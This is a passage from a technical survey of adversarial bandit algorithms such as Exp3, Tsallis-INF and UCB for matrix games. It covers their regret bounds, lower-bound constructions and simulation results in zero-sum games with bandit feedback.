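4. Comparing the two limits on W and taking expected values bounds the external regret by (e − 1)γT + K ln K / γ.

More exploration raises the first term of the bound and lowers the second. The best choice of γ gives

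2.63 × √(KT ln K).

In the running example with a million rounds and rewards of 1 or 0, this is about 3,100. The learner sets γ to about 0.0009, so it spends only about 900 rounds on pure exploration.

Auer and colleagues published this proof in 2002. Their 1995 version gave a regret bound of order T^(2/3), which for a million rounds is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring factors that depend on K. The earlier proof assumed the largest possible estimate, K/γ, in every round, whereas the later one uses the average in step 3. As with UCB for matrix games, a learner who doesn't know T can restart with longer and longer runs.

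### The limit, and how to reach it

No algorithm can do much better. Auer and colleagues prove this with ordinary coin tosses. One arm, picked at random, pays 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and all the others pay 1 with probability 1/2. They set ε to a quarter of √(K/T). Detecting a bias of this size takes on the order of 1/ε² pulls, which is 16T/K, but a learner with T rounds can pull the average arm only T/K times. It therefore often misses the good arm, and its expected regret is at least

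√(KT)/20,

as long as T is at least K. The limit doesn't contradict UCB1's logarithmic regret, because there the gap between the arms stays fixed as T grows, while here it shrinks.

These arms also form a matrix game with a single column, in which Nash-value regret and external regret are equal. So √(KT) is a lower bound on the worst-case Nash-value regret too, even for a learner who sees nature's actions.

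A factor of √(log K) still separated Exp3 from this limit. Audibert and Bubeck (2009), in *Minimax Policies for Adversarial and Stochastic Bandits*, removed it by changing how the estimates determine the probabilities. Apart from the uniform mixing, Exp3 picks the probabilities that maximise

Σ p_i Ĝ_i + H(p)/η,

where the entropy H(p) rewards spreading the probability over many arms. The exponential weights are the solution to this problem. One can instead reward spreading with 2Σ√p_i in place of H(p), and the solution becomes

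p_i = 1 / (η(C − Ĝ_i))²,

with C chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If η times an arm's estimated deficit is 10, Exp3 without mixing gives that arm a probability of about 0.00005, while the new rule gives it about 0.008. The new rule therefore keeps exploring without any forced exploration.

Bubeck (2019), in the blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, shows where the logarithm goes. Leaving out constants, the two regret bounds are

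entropy: ln K / η + ηKT

square roots: √K / η + η√K T.

The first term depends on how large the reward for spreading can get, and the second comes from noise in the estimates. Using square roots instead of entropy increases the first term but reduces the second by more. With the best η, the entropy bound is of order √(KT log K) and the square-root bound is of order √(KT). The logarithm multiplies the bound by only about 1.5 for ten arms and 2.6 for a thousand, so the improvement matters more to theory than to most applications.

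### When nature turns out to be harmless

The square-root rule also turned out to keep regret low whether rewards are stochastic or adversarial, though nobody had designed it to do both. Bubeck and Alex Slivkins had built an algorithm for this purpose in 2012, with nearly logarithmic regret on stochastic rewards and nearly √(KT) regret on adversarial ones. It played as if the rewards were stochastic, but sampled the apparently inferior arms often enough to detect an adversary. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, proved that the square-root rule achieves both goals without testing for an adversary. They call it Tsallis-INF, after the Tsallis entropy, a family of measures that includes the sum of square roots. Its learning rate falls like 1/√t, so it doesn't require T in advance.

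The proof starts from a sharper regret bound,

regret ≤ c × Σ_t Σ_i √(p_i(t)/t),

where c is a constant and the inner sum leaves out the best arm. The bound is never more than order √(KT), and it shrinks if the learner rarely plays inferior arms. In a stochastic problem the regret is also equal to the sum of Δ_i p_i(t), where Δ_i is the gap between arm i's mean and the best mean. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means,

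c√(p_i(t)/t) ≤ ½ Δ_i p_i(t) + ½ c²/(t Δ_i).

Summed over arms and rounds, the first term on the right is half the regret. Moving it to the left side leaves

regret ≤ c² × Σ_i (1 + ln T)/Δ_i.

So the regret is logarithmic, even though the learner never tests whether the rewards are stochastic. The constant can be large. In the simplified version Bubeck presents, c is 10, so c² is 100.

The guarantee weakens gradually if nature corrupts some of the rewards. Let B be the total corruption, counting for each round the largest change to any arm's reward, and let L be the sum of the terms log T/Δ_i. The corruption changes the regret by at most 2B compared with the sum of Δ_i p_i(t), and the same argument then gives a bound of order

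L + √(BL).

Suppose nature tosses a fair coin in the running example, so that arm 1 is better by 1/6 on average. Over a million rounds, L is about 83. If nature corrupts a thousand rounds as badly as possible, the formula gives about 370, ignoring constants. It reaches the adversarial bound of √(KT), about 1,400, only if nature corrupts about 21,000 rounds.

Like any policy with logarithmic regret, Tsallis-INF can miss a temporary improvement in an arm it rarely pulls. This raises its dynamic regret, but if the improvement is short, the best single arm over the whole run stays the same, so missing the improvement adds nothing to the external regret.

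### Matrix games without seeing the columns

To use these algorithms in a matrix game, the learner treats the column nature chooses as a list of rewards, one for each arm. External regret is never smaller than Nash-value regret, so a learner with external regret of order √(KT) earns at least T·v minus a term of order √(KT), even if nature is adaptive. The learner needs to know the number of arms and the range of the rewards, but not which actions nature takes or how many it has. The commuter can therefore learn to do almost as well as the minimax mixture of routes just by timing each trip.

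The bound for UCB for matrix games contains an extra factor of √M, whereas Auer and colleagues stress that their guarantee for Exp3 doesn't depend on the number of columns and holds even for infinitely many. For doctors who distinguish 100 traits among a million patients, the bound for UCB for matrix games is about 232,000, while Exp3's is still about 3,100. Exp3 can also be useful when the matrix is known but too large for linear programming, because the learner can run the algorithm on simulated rounds to approximate the minimax mixture.

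But these are upper bounds on the worst case, so they don't show that a learner should ignore nature's actions when it can see them. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that Exp3 doesn't use the matrix structure, so it can't quickly rule out arms that a good mixture wouldn't include. Observing nature's actions can also reduce the regret rate in a fixed game. Even without those observations, regret is logarithmic in some games when both players use Tsallis-INF.

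### What an expected value hides

The bounds so far limit the regret averaged over the learner's random draws, but the regret in a single run can be much higher. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite a result by Lattimore and Szepesvári that the variance of Exp3's regret can be of order T², which means its standard deviation can be of order T.

This can happen in a common version of Exp3 that uses losses (1 minus the reward) and has no forced exploration. Its expected regret is at most about 1,700 for two arms and a million rounds. Suppose the rewards are as follows.

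| | First 500,000 rounds | Last 500,000 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arm 1** | 1/2 | 1 | 750,000 |
| **Arm 2** | 1 | 0 | 500,000 |

Arm 2 has no losses in the first half, so the learner's probability of pulling arm 1 drops each time it does so and never rises. If that probability has fallen to one in a million with 400,000 rounds of the first half left, the chance that the learner pulls arm 1 again before halfway is about one in three.

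If the learner pulls arm 1 again, it divides the loss of 1/2 by one millionth and records an estimated loss of 500,000. Arm 2 loses only 1 per round in the second half, so it would need all 500,000 rounds to look equally bad. The learner therefore stays with arm 2 to the end and earns about 250,000 less than arm 1 would have. If the learner doesn't pull arm 1 again, the estimated loss stays at about 17,000. The learner then switches soon after halfway and earns over 230,000 more than either arm alone. The expected regret can be small because large gains in some runs offset large losses in others.

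Forced exploration helps by keeping the estimates below K/γ, which is of order √T. Auer and colleagues estimate that the variance of the total reward is then about T^(3/2), so the regret might still reach T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million rounds.

A better remedy is optimism. Cesa-Bianchi, in *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case*, describes a correction that adds

(1/p_i) × √(ln(KT/δ)/(KT))

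to every arm's estimated reward in every round, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. An arm with a small probability has the noisiest estimates and gets the largest bonus. With two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the bonus is 0.006 for an arm with probability 1/2 and about 3 for an arm with probability 0.001. The corrected total is then unlikely to fall below the arm's true total, so the learner rarely writes off a good arm because of one unlucky pull. With a bonus twice as large, Auer and colleagues prove that the regret in this case is at most about 31,000 with probability 99 per cent. That is ten times the bound on the expected regret, but it applies to the run that the learner actually gets.

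In 2015, Gergely Neu proposed another correction, which divides the loss by p_i plus a small constant. In the example, a constant of 0.0004 would reduce the estimated loss from 500,000 to about 1,200.

The best possible high-probability bound depends on whether nature can react to the learner. For an oblivious nature it is of order √(KT log(1/δ)). Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*, proved that for an adaptive nature it is of order

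√(KT log(K/δ)),

when δ is small and T is large. An algorithm that reaches this rate was already known, but no one had shown that the log K was necessary. With 1,000 arms and δ = 0.01, it makes the bound about 60 per cent larger.

Their proof for a large number of arms uses a nature that withdraws rewards as the learner finds them:

1. Nature secretly picks about K/32 favoured arms. Each pays a small bonus, of average size proportional to ε, until the learner has pulled it 4T/K times. Nature then withdraws the bonus.
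2. The learner can collect bonuses in at most T/8 rounds, which is K/32 times 4T/K.
3. A favoured arm that still pays the bonus at the end would have paid it in all T rounds. If even one such arm is left, the learner's regret is of order εT.
4. To avoid this, the learner would have to find and use up every favoured arm. Nature makes ε of order √(K log K / T), small enough that 4T/K pulls of each arm are too few to identify them all reliably. With substantial probability, at least one is left.

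An oblivious nature can't follow this plan, because it doesn't know which arms the learner has used up.

The construction forces an average regret of the same order. This is consistent with the √(KT) bound, which has no logarithm, because the two results choose the comparison arm at different times. The √(KT) bound compares the learner with one arm fixed before averaging over all possible runs, while the new lower bound uses the best arm in each run, picked after nature has reacted. *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2010) treats these as separate kinds of regret. Nash-value regret compares the learner with T·v, which is fixed from the start, so the new lower bound does not directly apply to it.

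### Exploiting a weak opponent

Low external regret doesn't require the learner to find the minimax mixture. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent favours scissors, so Exp3 settles on rock. Rock wins 0.4 per round on average, while scissors would break even. If the opponent then switches to paper, every play of rock earns −1.

The learner's past success delays its response. After 100,000 rounds, rock has an estimated total payoff of about 40,000 and scissors about 0. Once the opponent plays only paper, rock loses 1 per round and scissors gains 1, so scissors catches up after about 20,000 rounds. Until then the learner loses nearly every round. Restarting Exp3 from time to time would shorten the delay.

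O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that Exp3 does not in general solve the robust bandit problem. This is right if "robust" means hard to exploit at any moment. But over all 120,000 rounds Exp3 still earns about 20,000, while the equal mixture earns nothing on average. The guarantee on Exp3's total reward holds throughout, because it can lose heavily after a switch only if it has built up a large lead beforehand.

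Exp3 approaches the minimax mixture against an opponent who knows the learner's probabilities and always plays the best response. Against such an opponent, every other mixture earns less than the game value, so a learner with low regret has to play close to the minimax mixture in most rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues observed this convergence in rock-paper-scissors, although it was slow. When two copies of Exp3 played each other, their strategies kept circling the equal mixture without settling on it.

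## Can the loss grow more slowly than the square root of time?

No method can improve on √T in the worst case, but on a fixed stochastic bandit UCB1's regret grows only like log T. O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that such a bound for fixed matrix games "is not possible in general against all opponents", though it might be possible in easier cases such as self-play.

By September 2026, researchers had shown that a learner who sees nature's actions can keep its Nash-value regret to order log² T in every fixed finite game, and to order log T in some of them. Here log² T means (log T)². The difference from √T is large in long runs but not in short ones:

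| Rounds T | log T | log² T | √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 48 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 191 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 21 | 429 | 31,623 |

These bounds are consistent with the worst-case rate of √(KT), which comes from choosing a different matrix for each T, with gaps that shrink as T grows. A fixed-game bound keeps the matrix the same as T grows and multiplies log T or log² T by a constant that depends on the matrix. For two arms with a gap of Δ, the loss is of order log T/Δ. Over a million rounds, this is about 140 for a gap of 0.1 and 14,000 for a gap of 0.001. The second figure is useless because pulling the worse arm every time would lose only 1,000.

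### Why small errors are expensive

Small estimation errors can add to the loss in a game where the learner has to randomise, whereas in a stochastic bandit they add nothing once the learner has identified the best arm. Suppose that in the running example the learner plays arm 1 with probability 1/3 + u instead of 1/3. It then earns 2u/3 more than the game value if nature plays 1, and u/3 less if nature plays 2. If nature knows the matrix, it can always pick the column where the error lowers the learner's payoff. After t rounds the error is typically of order 1/√t, and losses of that size add up to order √T over T rounds.

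Maiti and colleagues give an example in which a learner that looks only at rewards cannot avoid such a loss.

| | Nature plays 1 | Nature plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm 1** | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Arm 2** | 0 | 1 |

The minimax mixture plays arm 1 with probability 2/3, and the game's value is 1/2. If nature tosses a fair coin, both arms earn 1/2 on average. Algorithms such as Hedge, Exp3 and Tsallis-INF then treat the arms alike and play each about half the time on average.

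Now suppose nature plays 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/(100√T). Arm 1 earns 1/(200√T) more than before and arm 2 earns 1/(100√T) less, so an even split earns 1/(400√T) less than the game value. Over T rounds the loss is √T/400, and T rounds are too few to detect the shift. The minimax mixture would lose nothing, because it plays arm 1 twice as often as arm 2 and the two changes cancel.

Over a million rounds, √T/400 is only 2.5. A shift ten times as large would still be hard to detect and would cause a loss of about 25. The example matters because the loss grows as √T, which rules out any bound of order log T or log² T for these algorithms.

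### How nature exploits UCB for matrix games

UCB for matrix games does use nature's actions, but it also loses more than necessary. Maiti and colleagues prove this on the running example, without any noise in the rewards. A simplified version of their argument for a million rounds goes as follows:

1. For the first 500,000 rounds, nature plays its own minimax mixture, choosing column 1 a third of the time. The learner earns 2/9 per round on average whatever it does, so this phase costs nature nothing.
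2. The learner has now seen column 1 half as often as column 2, so its bonuses there are larger. Its optimistic matrix therefore makes column 1 look too harmless, and it plays arm 1 with probability 0.326 instead of 0.333.
3. Nature switches to column 1 in every round. The learner now loses about 0.005 per round.
4. Each round adds an observation of column 1 and shrinks the bonuses a little. The learner needs about 167,000 rounds to get back to 1/3, and by then it has lost roughly 350.

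With the same plan for a hundred million rounds, the learner loses roughly 4,000. The loss is of order √(T log T), and the bonuses alone cause it, since every average in the learner's records is exactly right. Maiti and colleagues suggest that the algorithm corrects itself too slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, its probabilities move by about 1/T^(3/2) per round, whereas those in their own algorithms move by about 1/T.

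### Responding to nature's last move

The faster correction works because nature can exploit an error only by playing a particular column, and the learner sees which one. In the running example, let u again be the error in the probability of arm 1. Let g be the advantage of arm 1 over arm 2 in the column that nature just played, which is 2/3 for column 1 and −1/3 for column 2. The learner's surplus over the game value in that round is u × g on average. After the round, the learner changes its probability by a small step in the direction of g:

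new u = u + ηg.

Squaring both sides gives u² + 2ηug + η²g², so the change in u² contains the surplus ug. Adding up all the rounds and rearranging gives

total loss = (first u² − last u²)/(2η) + (η/2) × (sum of g²).

Suppose the first error is 0.001, the run lasts a million rounds, and η is one millionth. Then the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 0.22, so the learner loses less than 1 in total whatever nature does. If the learner had kept its original mixture, nature could have made it lose 333 by playing 2 in every round.

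If nature plays column 2 every time, the learner reaches the correct mixture after about 3,000 rounds. It then plays arm 2 too often for a minimax mixture, but this earns it a surplus as long as nature keeps playing column 2. If nature switches back and forth, the learner's gains and losses nearly cancel.

In practice the learner has to estimate g. An error of about 1/√T in g adds only about 1/T to the loss per round if u is also about 1/√T, because the two are multiplied. Maiti and colleagues therefore confine the adjustments to a narrow band around the estimated minimax mixture. Their algorithm recomputes the estimates whenever the number of rounds has doubled, which happens about log T times. The loss between updates includes another factor of log T because the estimates have to be reliable throughout the run, so the total loss grows as log² T.

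Their algorithm for games of any size needs the learner to see nature's action and a noisy copy of the whole matrix after every round. It first works out which arms and columns belong to the minimax strategies, then starts the adjustments. The constant in the bound can grow exponentially with the number of arms in the minimax mixture.

Under bandit feedback, they prove a log² T bound only for two-by-two games with a unique pair of minimax strategies in the main theorem, and extend it to other two-by-two games in an appendix. The main bound is

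c₁ log T/Δ³ + c₂ log² T/Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. Larger games are harder because nature can reveal some columns much less often than others, which leaves the learner with estimates of very uneven quality.

None of this helps with external regret. Maiti and colleagues prove that in any two-by-two game whose unique minimax strategies mix both actions, nature can force external regret of order √T, even if the learner knows the matrix exactly. As in rock-paper-scissors, nature shifts its mixture so slightly that the learner can't tell which arm has become better. A learner who plays the minimax mixture still earns the game value, and so has a Nash-value regret of 0. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can achieve both √T external regret and Nash-value regret of order log² T or similar.

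### Games in which one arm is enough

Ito and colleagues obtain log T regret by comparing the learner with the pure-strategy maximin value, the most that a learner can guarantee without randomising. They call the shortfall *pure-strategy maximin regret*. It is never larger than Nash-value regret, and the two are equal if a single arm guarantees the game value, as in the following game, where arm 1 guarantees 0.5.

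| | Nature plays 1 | Nature plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm 1** | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Arm 2** | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Arm 1 with column 1 is a *strict pure equilibrium*, because either player would do strictly worse by switching alone. The learner would lose 0.2 by switching to arm 2, and nature would give away 0.2 by switching to column 2. Call these gaps Δ_r and Δ_c. (In larger games there is a Δ_r for every other arm, and Δ_c is the smallest gap among nature's other columns.)

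Ito and colleagues prove that Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret in every game with a strict pure equilibrium, although the learner sees only its rewards and nature may behave arbitrarily. Earlier logarithmic bounds for the algorithm had required nearly stochastic rewards, or an opponent running the same algorithm. The proof treats each round in which nature leaves its equilibrium column as a corrupted round. Let C be the expected number of such rounds and let L be the sum of (1 + log T)/Δ_r over the other arms. Compared with always playing the equilibrium arm, the learner loses at most

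361L + 38√(CL).

But each time nature leaves its column, the equilibrium arm earns at least Δ_c more than the game value. The Nash-value regret is therefore at most

361L + 38√(CL) − CΔ_c.

The middle term grows more slowly than the last one, so the total has a maximum of 361L(1 + 1/Δ_c). Nature can confuse the learner only by giving it extra reward, and beyond a certain point that reward exceeds the loss the confusion causes.

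The constant is large. For the game above and a million rounds, this bound is about 160,000, while the general √(KT) bound for the same algorithm is about 11,300. The logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one only after about 400 million rounds. Ito and colleagues made no attempt to optimise the factor of 361, but they prove that some dependence on the product of the gaps is unavoidable. For small gaps and large T, every learner that sees only its rewards must lose at least the order of

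1/(Δ_r Δ_c), or √T if that is smaller,

in some two-by-two game with these gaps.

Their construction gives arm 2 a large reward in the column that nature rarely plays. Suppose arm 1 has a mean reward of 0 in column 1 and 0.01 in column 2, while arm 2 has mean rewards of −0.01 and 0.99. If nature plays column 2 in 0.88 per cent of rounds, the occasional large reward offsets most of arm 2's disadvantage, and the arms differ by only 0.0013 on average. When individual rewards are 1 or −1, the learner needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to detect this difference. If it splits its pulls evenly for 600,000 rounds, it loses about 330.

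A learner who sees the columns can compare the arms in column 1 alone. Maximin-UCB, the deterministic relative of UCB for matrix games that Ito and colleagues designed, uses this information. Its regret is at most of order

Σ (Δ_ij + log T/Δ_ij),

where Δ_ij is the amount by which a pair pays less than the pure-strategy maximin value, and the sum covers only pairs that do pay less.

If the estimates are optimistic, the arm that Maximin-UCB picks has an estimate of at least the maximin value in every column. When a pair whose true mean reward is Δ_ij below that value comes up, its estimate must therefore be too high by at least Δ_ij. The bonus is large enough to allow this only for the pair's first log T/Δ_ij² or so observations, each of which adds Δ_ij to the loss. Nature's ability to predict the arm doesn't matter, because the benchmark already assumes a predictable learner.

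Neither algorithm has the better bound in every game. Suppose arm 1's reward is 0 in column 1 and ε in column 2, while arm 2's is −1 in column 1 and 1 in column 2. Tsallis-INF's bound is of order log T/ε, because nature raises arm 1's reward by only ε when it leaves column 1. Maximin-UCB's bound is of order log T, because the only arm-column pair with a reward below the game value is 1 below it. If arm 1's rewards are instead 0 and 1, and arm 2's are −1 and −ε, Maximin-UCB's bound becomes order log T/ε, because one pair is now only ε below the value, and Tsallis-INF's becomes order log T.

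Self-play is easier still, as O'Donoghue and colleagues expected. In *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025) study a single controller that chooses both the arm and the column. It tries all pairs and discards those that cannot be close to a pure equilibrium, and its regret is of order log(TΔ²)/Δ for a suitable gap Δ. The controller can inspect any column, so the result doesn't carry over to cases when nature hides a column.

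### What seeing nature's actions is worth

Without a strict pure equilibrium, a learner that sees only its rewards can't in general do better than √T, even in a fixed game. Ito and colleagues show this with a small example that can be described as a clinical trial. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all ordinary patients. For patients with a rare trait, one treatment still cures half and the other cures nobody, but the doctors don't know which is which.

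Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients in a trial have the trait. The overall cure rates are then 50 per cent and 49.5 per cent. With 5,000 patients on each treatment, the difference is only half its standard error of one percentage point, so the doctors can't tell which treatment is worse. If they keep splitting the patients evenly, they lose about 25 cures. In a trial with a million patients, of whom 1,000 have the trait, the difference is again half a standard error, and an even split loses about 250 cures.

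If the doctors record the trait, they need to look only at the patients who have it. After the harmful treatment has failed a dozen of them in a row, the doctors have little doubt about it, and the trial has lost about six cures. This loss hardly depends on the size of the trial.

The example has only two possible matrices, one for each answer to the doctors' question. They stay the same as T grows, and only nature's mixture changes. A bound of the form "constant times log² T" therefore cannot hold for both matrices, even if each has its own constant, however large. If it did, the larger constant would work for both, and the loss could not grow like √T in either.

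Maiti and colleagues prove that a learner that doesn't see nature's actions must still lose on the order of √T in some two-by-two games, even if it sees a noisy copy of the entire matrix in every round. Two matrices whose entries differ by about 1/√T can have different minimax mixtures, and a nature that always plays the best response can exploit a learner that uses the wrong one. In terms of the formula for u and g, the learner can estimate the advantage of each arm in every column, but it doesn't know which column to respond to.

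### A log² T bound for every finite game

Zhang extends the log² T bound to games with any finite number of arms and columns, when the learner sees only its own reward and nature's action. The algorithm is called *Optimistic Payoff Balancing*, and its Nash-value regret satisfies

regret ≤ C(A) × log²(eT)

for every T, where C(A) is a finite constant that depends only on the matrix. Nature may know the matrix and react to the learner's mixed strategy, and the game may have many minimax strategies. The learner doesn't need to know T, because it plays a series of runs, each with a planned length H equal to the square of the previous one. Within a run, it does three things.

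The first is *optimistic completion*, which sets each entry to 1 until the learner has seen the corresponding pair h times. This adds at most 2hKM to the total loss, where h is of order log² H.

Next, the learner chooses a *reference strategy* in the interior of the set of nearly optimal mixtures. Suppose two arms are the same treatment under different names. If a minimax mixture gives that treatment a probability of 1/2, it may split this between the two names in any proportion. If it gives everything to one name, the other name's probability is zero and cannot be adjusted downwards. The learner therefore maximises a sum of logarithms, with one term for each arm's probability and one for the mixture's surplus over the game value in each column. Since logarithms fall steeply near zero, this keeps the probabilities and surpluses away from zero where possible. The learner then drops arms whose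 probability is still close to zero and notes which columns are *binding*, meaning that every minimax mixture earns exactly the game value against them.

Finally, the learner adjusts the mixture after each of nature's moves, as in the two-by-two case. All binding columns should give the same payoff against a minimax mixture, so the learner works with the differences between their payoffs. In the running example there is only one such difference, and adjusting it amounts to changing u. Larger games may have many, and the learner may measure some much more accurately than others. It handles them in order of accuracy, skips any that might follow from those already chosen, and allows larger adjustments where its estimates are less certain. It also shrinks towards zero its estimates of how each column should move the mixture, so that an effect that is really zero never causes a move.

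The proof compares two totals over a stretch between rebuilds of the estimates. Let V be the accumulated cost of estimation errors and U the surplus available from an imbalance in nature's play. Nature can make V large only by playing some columns many times while avoiding those that would improve the poor estimates. That is an imbalance, so it makes U large too. Let ℓ be a quantity of order log H, and let ε be the desired accuracy of the estimates. The proof shows that

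V ≤ aℓ + aεU, and loss ≤ bℓ + bV − U,

where a and b depend on the matrix. Substituting the first bound into the second gives

loss ≤ b(1 + a)ℓ + (abε − 1)U.

Once ε is below 1/(ab), the last term cannot be positive, and the loss over the stretch is of order log H. The learner rebuilds its estimates whenever the count of some entry reaches h, 2h, 4h and so on, which happens on the order of log H times. The total loss is therefore of order log² H, the same as for optimistic completion.

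This shows that √T is avoidable in a fixed game, but it does not fully refute the 2021 conjecture, which concerned log T. Ito and colleagues achieve log T if a single arm guarantees the game value. For games that require a mixture of arms, the proved rate is log² T, and Zhang gives no lower bound to show whether the extra logarithm is necessary.

### How large is the constant?

Zhang gives no formula for C(A) and no way to compute it. The proof works only for runs above some length that depends on the matrix, and C(A) has to be large enough to cover everything the learner might lose before then. That length can be enormous, because the algorithm sets ε to 1/√ℓ, which falls very slowly. In a two-by-two game, ε is still about 0.10 in the run that starts after round 65,814 and lasts 4.3 billion rounds. Halving ε would take a run of about 10⁴⁰ rounds.

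In the running example, the learner chooses its reference strategy from all mixtures whose guarantee is within 2ε, or about 0.21, of the game's value. The value is only 0.22, so almost any mixture qualifies, and the interior choice plays arm 1 with probability 0.53 instead of 0.33. At this mixture, column 1 doesn't appear to be binding. That leaves one binding column and no differences to adjust, so the learner keeps the same mixture for the rest of the run.

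Nature can exploit this by playing its minimax mixture until the learner has seen every pair about 17,800 times, then playing action 2 in every round. The learner loses about 0.065 per round, more than a quarter of the game value, and about 280 million by the end of the run. Exp3's bound for the same number of rounds is about 203,000, and Exp3 doesn't need to see nature's actions.

C(A) must therefore be at least 500,000 in this game for the theorem to hold. With a constant that large, the log² T bound doesn't fall below Exp3's until about 10¹⁷ rounds. Different settings for ε and the other thresholds might make the algorithm far more useful, but the theorem covers only the published settings, and Zhang reports no experiments.

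## How do the policies compare in experiments?

A bound with a constant in the hundreds of thousands gives little idea of how a policy will do over a thousand rounds. Simulations are more informative about short runs, but most use small, artificial games, and the ranking of the policies depends heavily on how nature behaves.

### Ten arms and a changing nature

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested six policies on a robust bandit problem with ten arms and five actions for nature. They drew the matrix entries from N(0.5, 2.0), a normal distribution with mean 0.5, but did not specify whether 2.0 is the variance or the standard deviation. Each policy played 1,000 rounds, with 100 random seeds. In one version, nature drew its actions from a mixture that changed at random every 50 rounds. In the other, nature knew the matrix and the learner's mixed strategy, and always chose the most harmful reply.

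Two of the policies were "naive": ordinary UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignore nature's actions.

| Policy | Negative rounds, changing nature | Mean reward, changing nature | Negative rounds, best-responding nature | Mean reward, best-responding nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-learning | 0.7% | 0.935 | 5.1% | 0.421 |
| Thompson sampling for matrix games | 2.3% | 0.787 | 37.4% | 0.027 |
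| UCB for matrix games | 3.4% | 0.995 | 18.8% | 0.299 |
| Exp3 | 9.0% | 1.092 | 19.5% | 0.180 |
| Naive UCB | 14.1% | 1.269 | 100.0% | −1.710 |
| Naive Thompson sampling | 15.9% | 1.159 | 100.0% | −1.703 |

When nature was changeable but not hostile, naive UCB averaged 0.334 more reward per round than K-learning, but its reward was negative 20 times as often. K-learning is more robust because it also guards against columns that nature is rarely playing, while naive UCB favours whichever arm has done best so far. Against a hostile nature, K-learning had both the highest mean reward and the fewest negative rounds.

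K-learning does 0.334 per round worse if nature is indifferent and 2.131 per round better if nature is hostile. By a rough calculation, a learner who cares only about the average and doesn't know which nature it faces is therefore better off with K-learning if the chance of a hostile nature is above about 14 per cent.

That threshold is probably too low for most matrices, because the naive policies did surprisingly badly. If nature can predict the next arm and picks the worst column for it, each arm always yields its smallest entry. The naive learner then faces an ordinary stochastic bandit and should settle on the arm whose smallest entry is largest. If the standard deviation is 2, this entry is about 0.1 in a typical matrix of this size, and below −1.4 in fewer than one matrix in a hundred. Pulling arms at random would earn about −1.8, which is close to the published −1.7. With a variance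 of 2 it would earn about −1.1, so the results fit a standard deviation of 2 better. Either the matrix was unusually bad for predictable learners, or the naive policies had learned very little after 1,000 rounds. If naive UCB had earned 0.1 against the hostile nature, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would be about 50 per cent.

K-learning's figure of 0.7 per cent negative rounds must refer to rewards averaged over the random draws, not to the rewards a learner would collect. More than a third of the entries in such a matrix are negative, and the results against a best-responding nature suggest that every arm had some, so any policy would receive negative rewards quite often. In a clinical trial, this would mean that the expected outcome was almost never bad, although many individual patients might still do badly.

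No policy can average more than the game value against a best-responding nature, so the value was at least about 0.421, K-learning's mean. A learner who knew the matrix would therefore have had a positive expected reward in every round. K-learning and UCB for matrix games had negative rounds because they were still learning the matrix, so these rounds should become rarer in longer runs.

UCB for matrix games had nearly as many negative rounds as Exp3 against the hostile nature, even though it saw nature's actions and Exp3 did not. This may be because its bonuses stayed large. If 1,000 rounds are spread evenly over 50 pairs, each pair comes up 20 times, and the bonus from the theorem is still about 1.4. That is large compared with the differences between the entries, so the learner would be playing a rather distorted game even at the end of the run.

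Exp3 was also at a disadvantage because O'Donoghue and colleagues set its exploration rate to √(K ln K / t), capped at 1. With ten arms, it therefore spends about 280 of the 1,000 rounds pulling arms uniformly at random. They doubted that any variant of Exp3 would do much better, but didn't test one.

### Rock-paper-scissors

O'Donoghue and colleagues also ran K-learning, Exp3 and the matrix versions of UCB and Thompson sampling on rock-paper-scissors, again for 1,000 rounds with 100 seeds. They added normal noise with variance 1 to every payoff. When two copies of a policy play each other, one player's loss is the other's gain, so ordinary regret can cancel out even if both play badly. They therefore measured *absolute regret*, which adds up the distance between the expected reward and the game value in each round, whichever player benefits.

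In self-play, K-learning and UCB had low absolute regret and soon came close to playing the three moves equally often. Thompson sampling also did well. Exp3's absolute regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds because its two copies kept circling that equal mixture.

*Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) proves that UCB for matrix games cannot behave this way. If both players use it, their absolute regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Optimism limits how far each player can fall below the game value, and neither can rise above it unless the other falls below.

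Thompson sampling had been one of the good policies, but it lost heavily against an opponent who knew the payoffs and the learner's probabilities. Against the same opponent, Exp3 slowly approached the equal mixture.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also played the policies against each other. K-learning and UCB both beat Exp3 easily, and UCB did slightly better than K-learning. But a thousand rounds is a short run for Exp3, whose standard bound, adjusted for payoffs between −1 and 1, still allows a loss of about 0.3 per round after that many rounds. Unlike Exp3, K-learning and UCB were also given the opponent's moves, so the results partly reflect the value of that information.

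K-learning and Thompson sampling also had the advantage of knowing the size of the noise and starting with a prior close to the truth. Their prior for each entry was normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the nine true entries have mean 0 and variance 2/3. K-learning's guarantee is an average over its prior, so its good results here don't show how it would do with a badly wrong prior.

### Policies that try to exploit nature

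Li and colleagues tested optimistic Thompson sampling, which keeps the largest of several posterior draws and aims for low external regret. Their random games had payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, up to 100 actions per player, and ten million rounds. They ran every setting 100 times. Their baseline was the best of several Exp3 variants they tried, which partly addresses concerns about its tuning.

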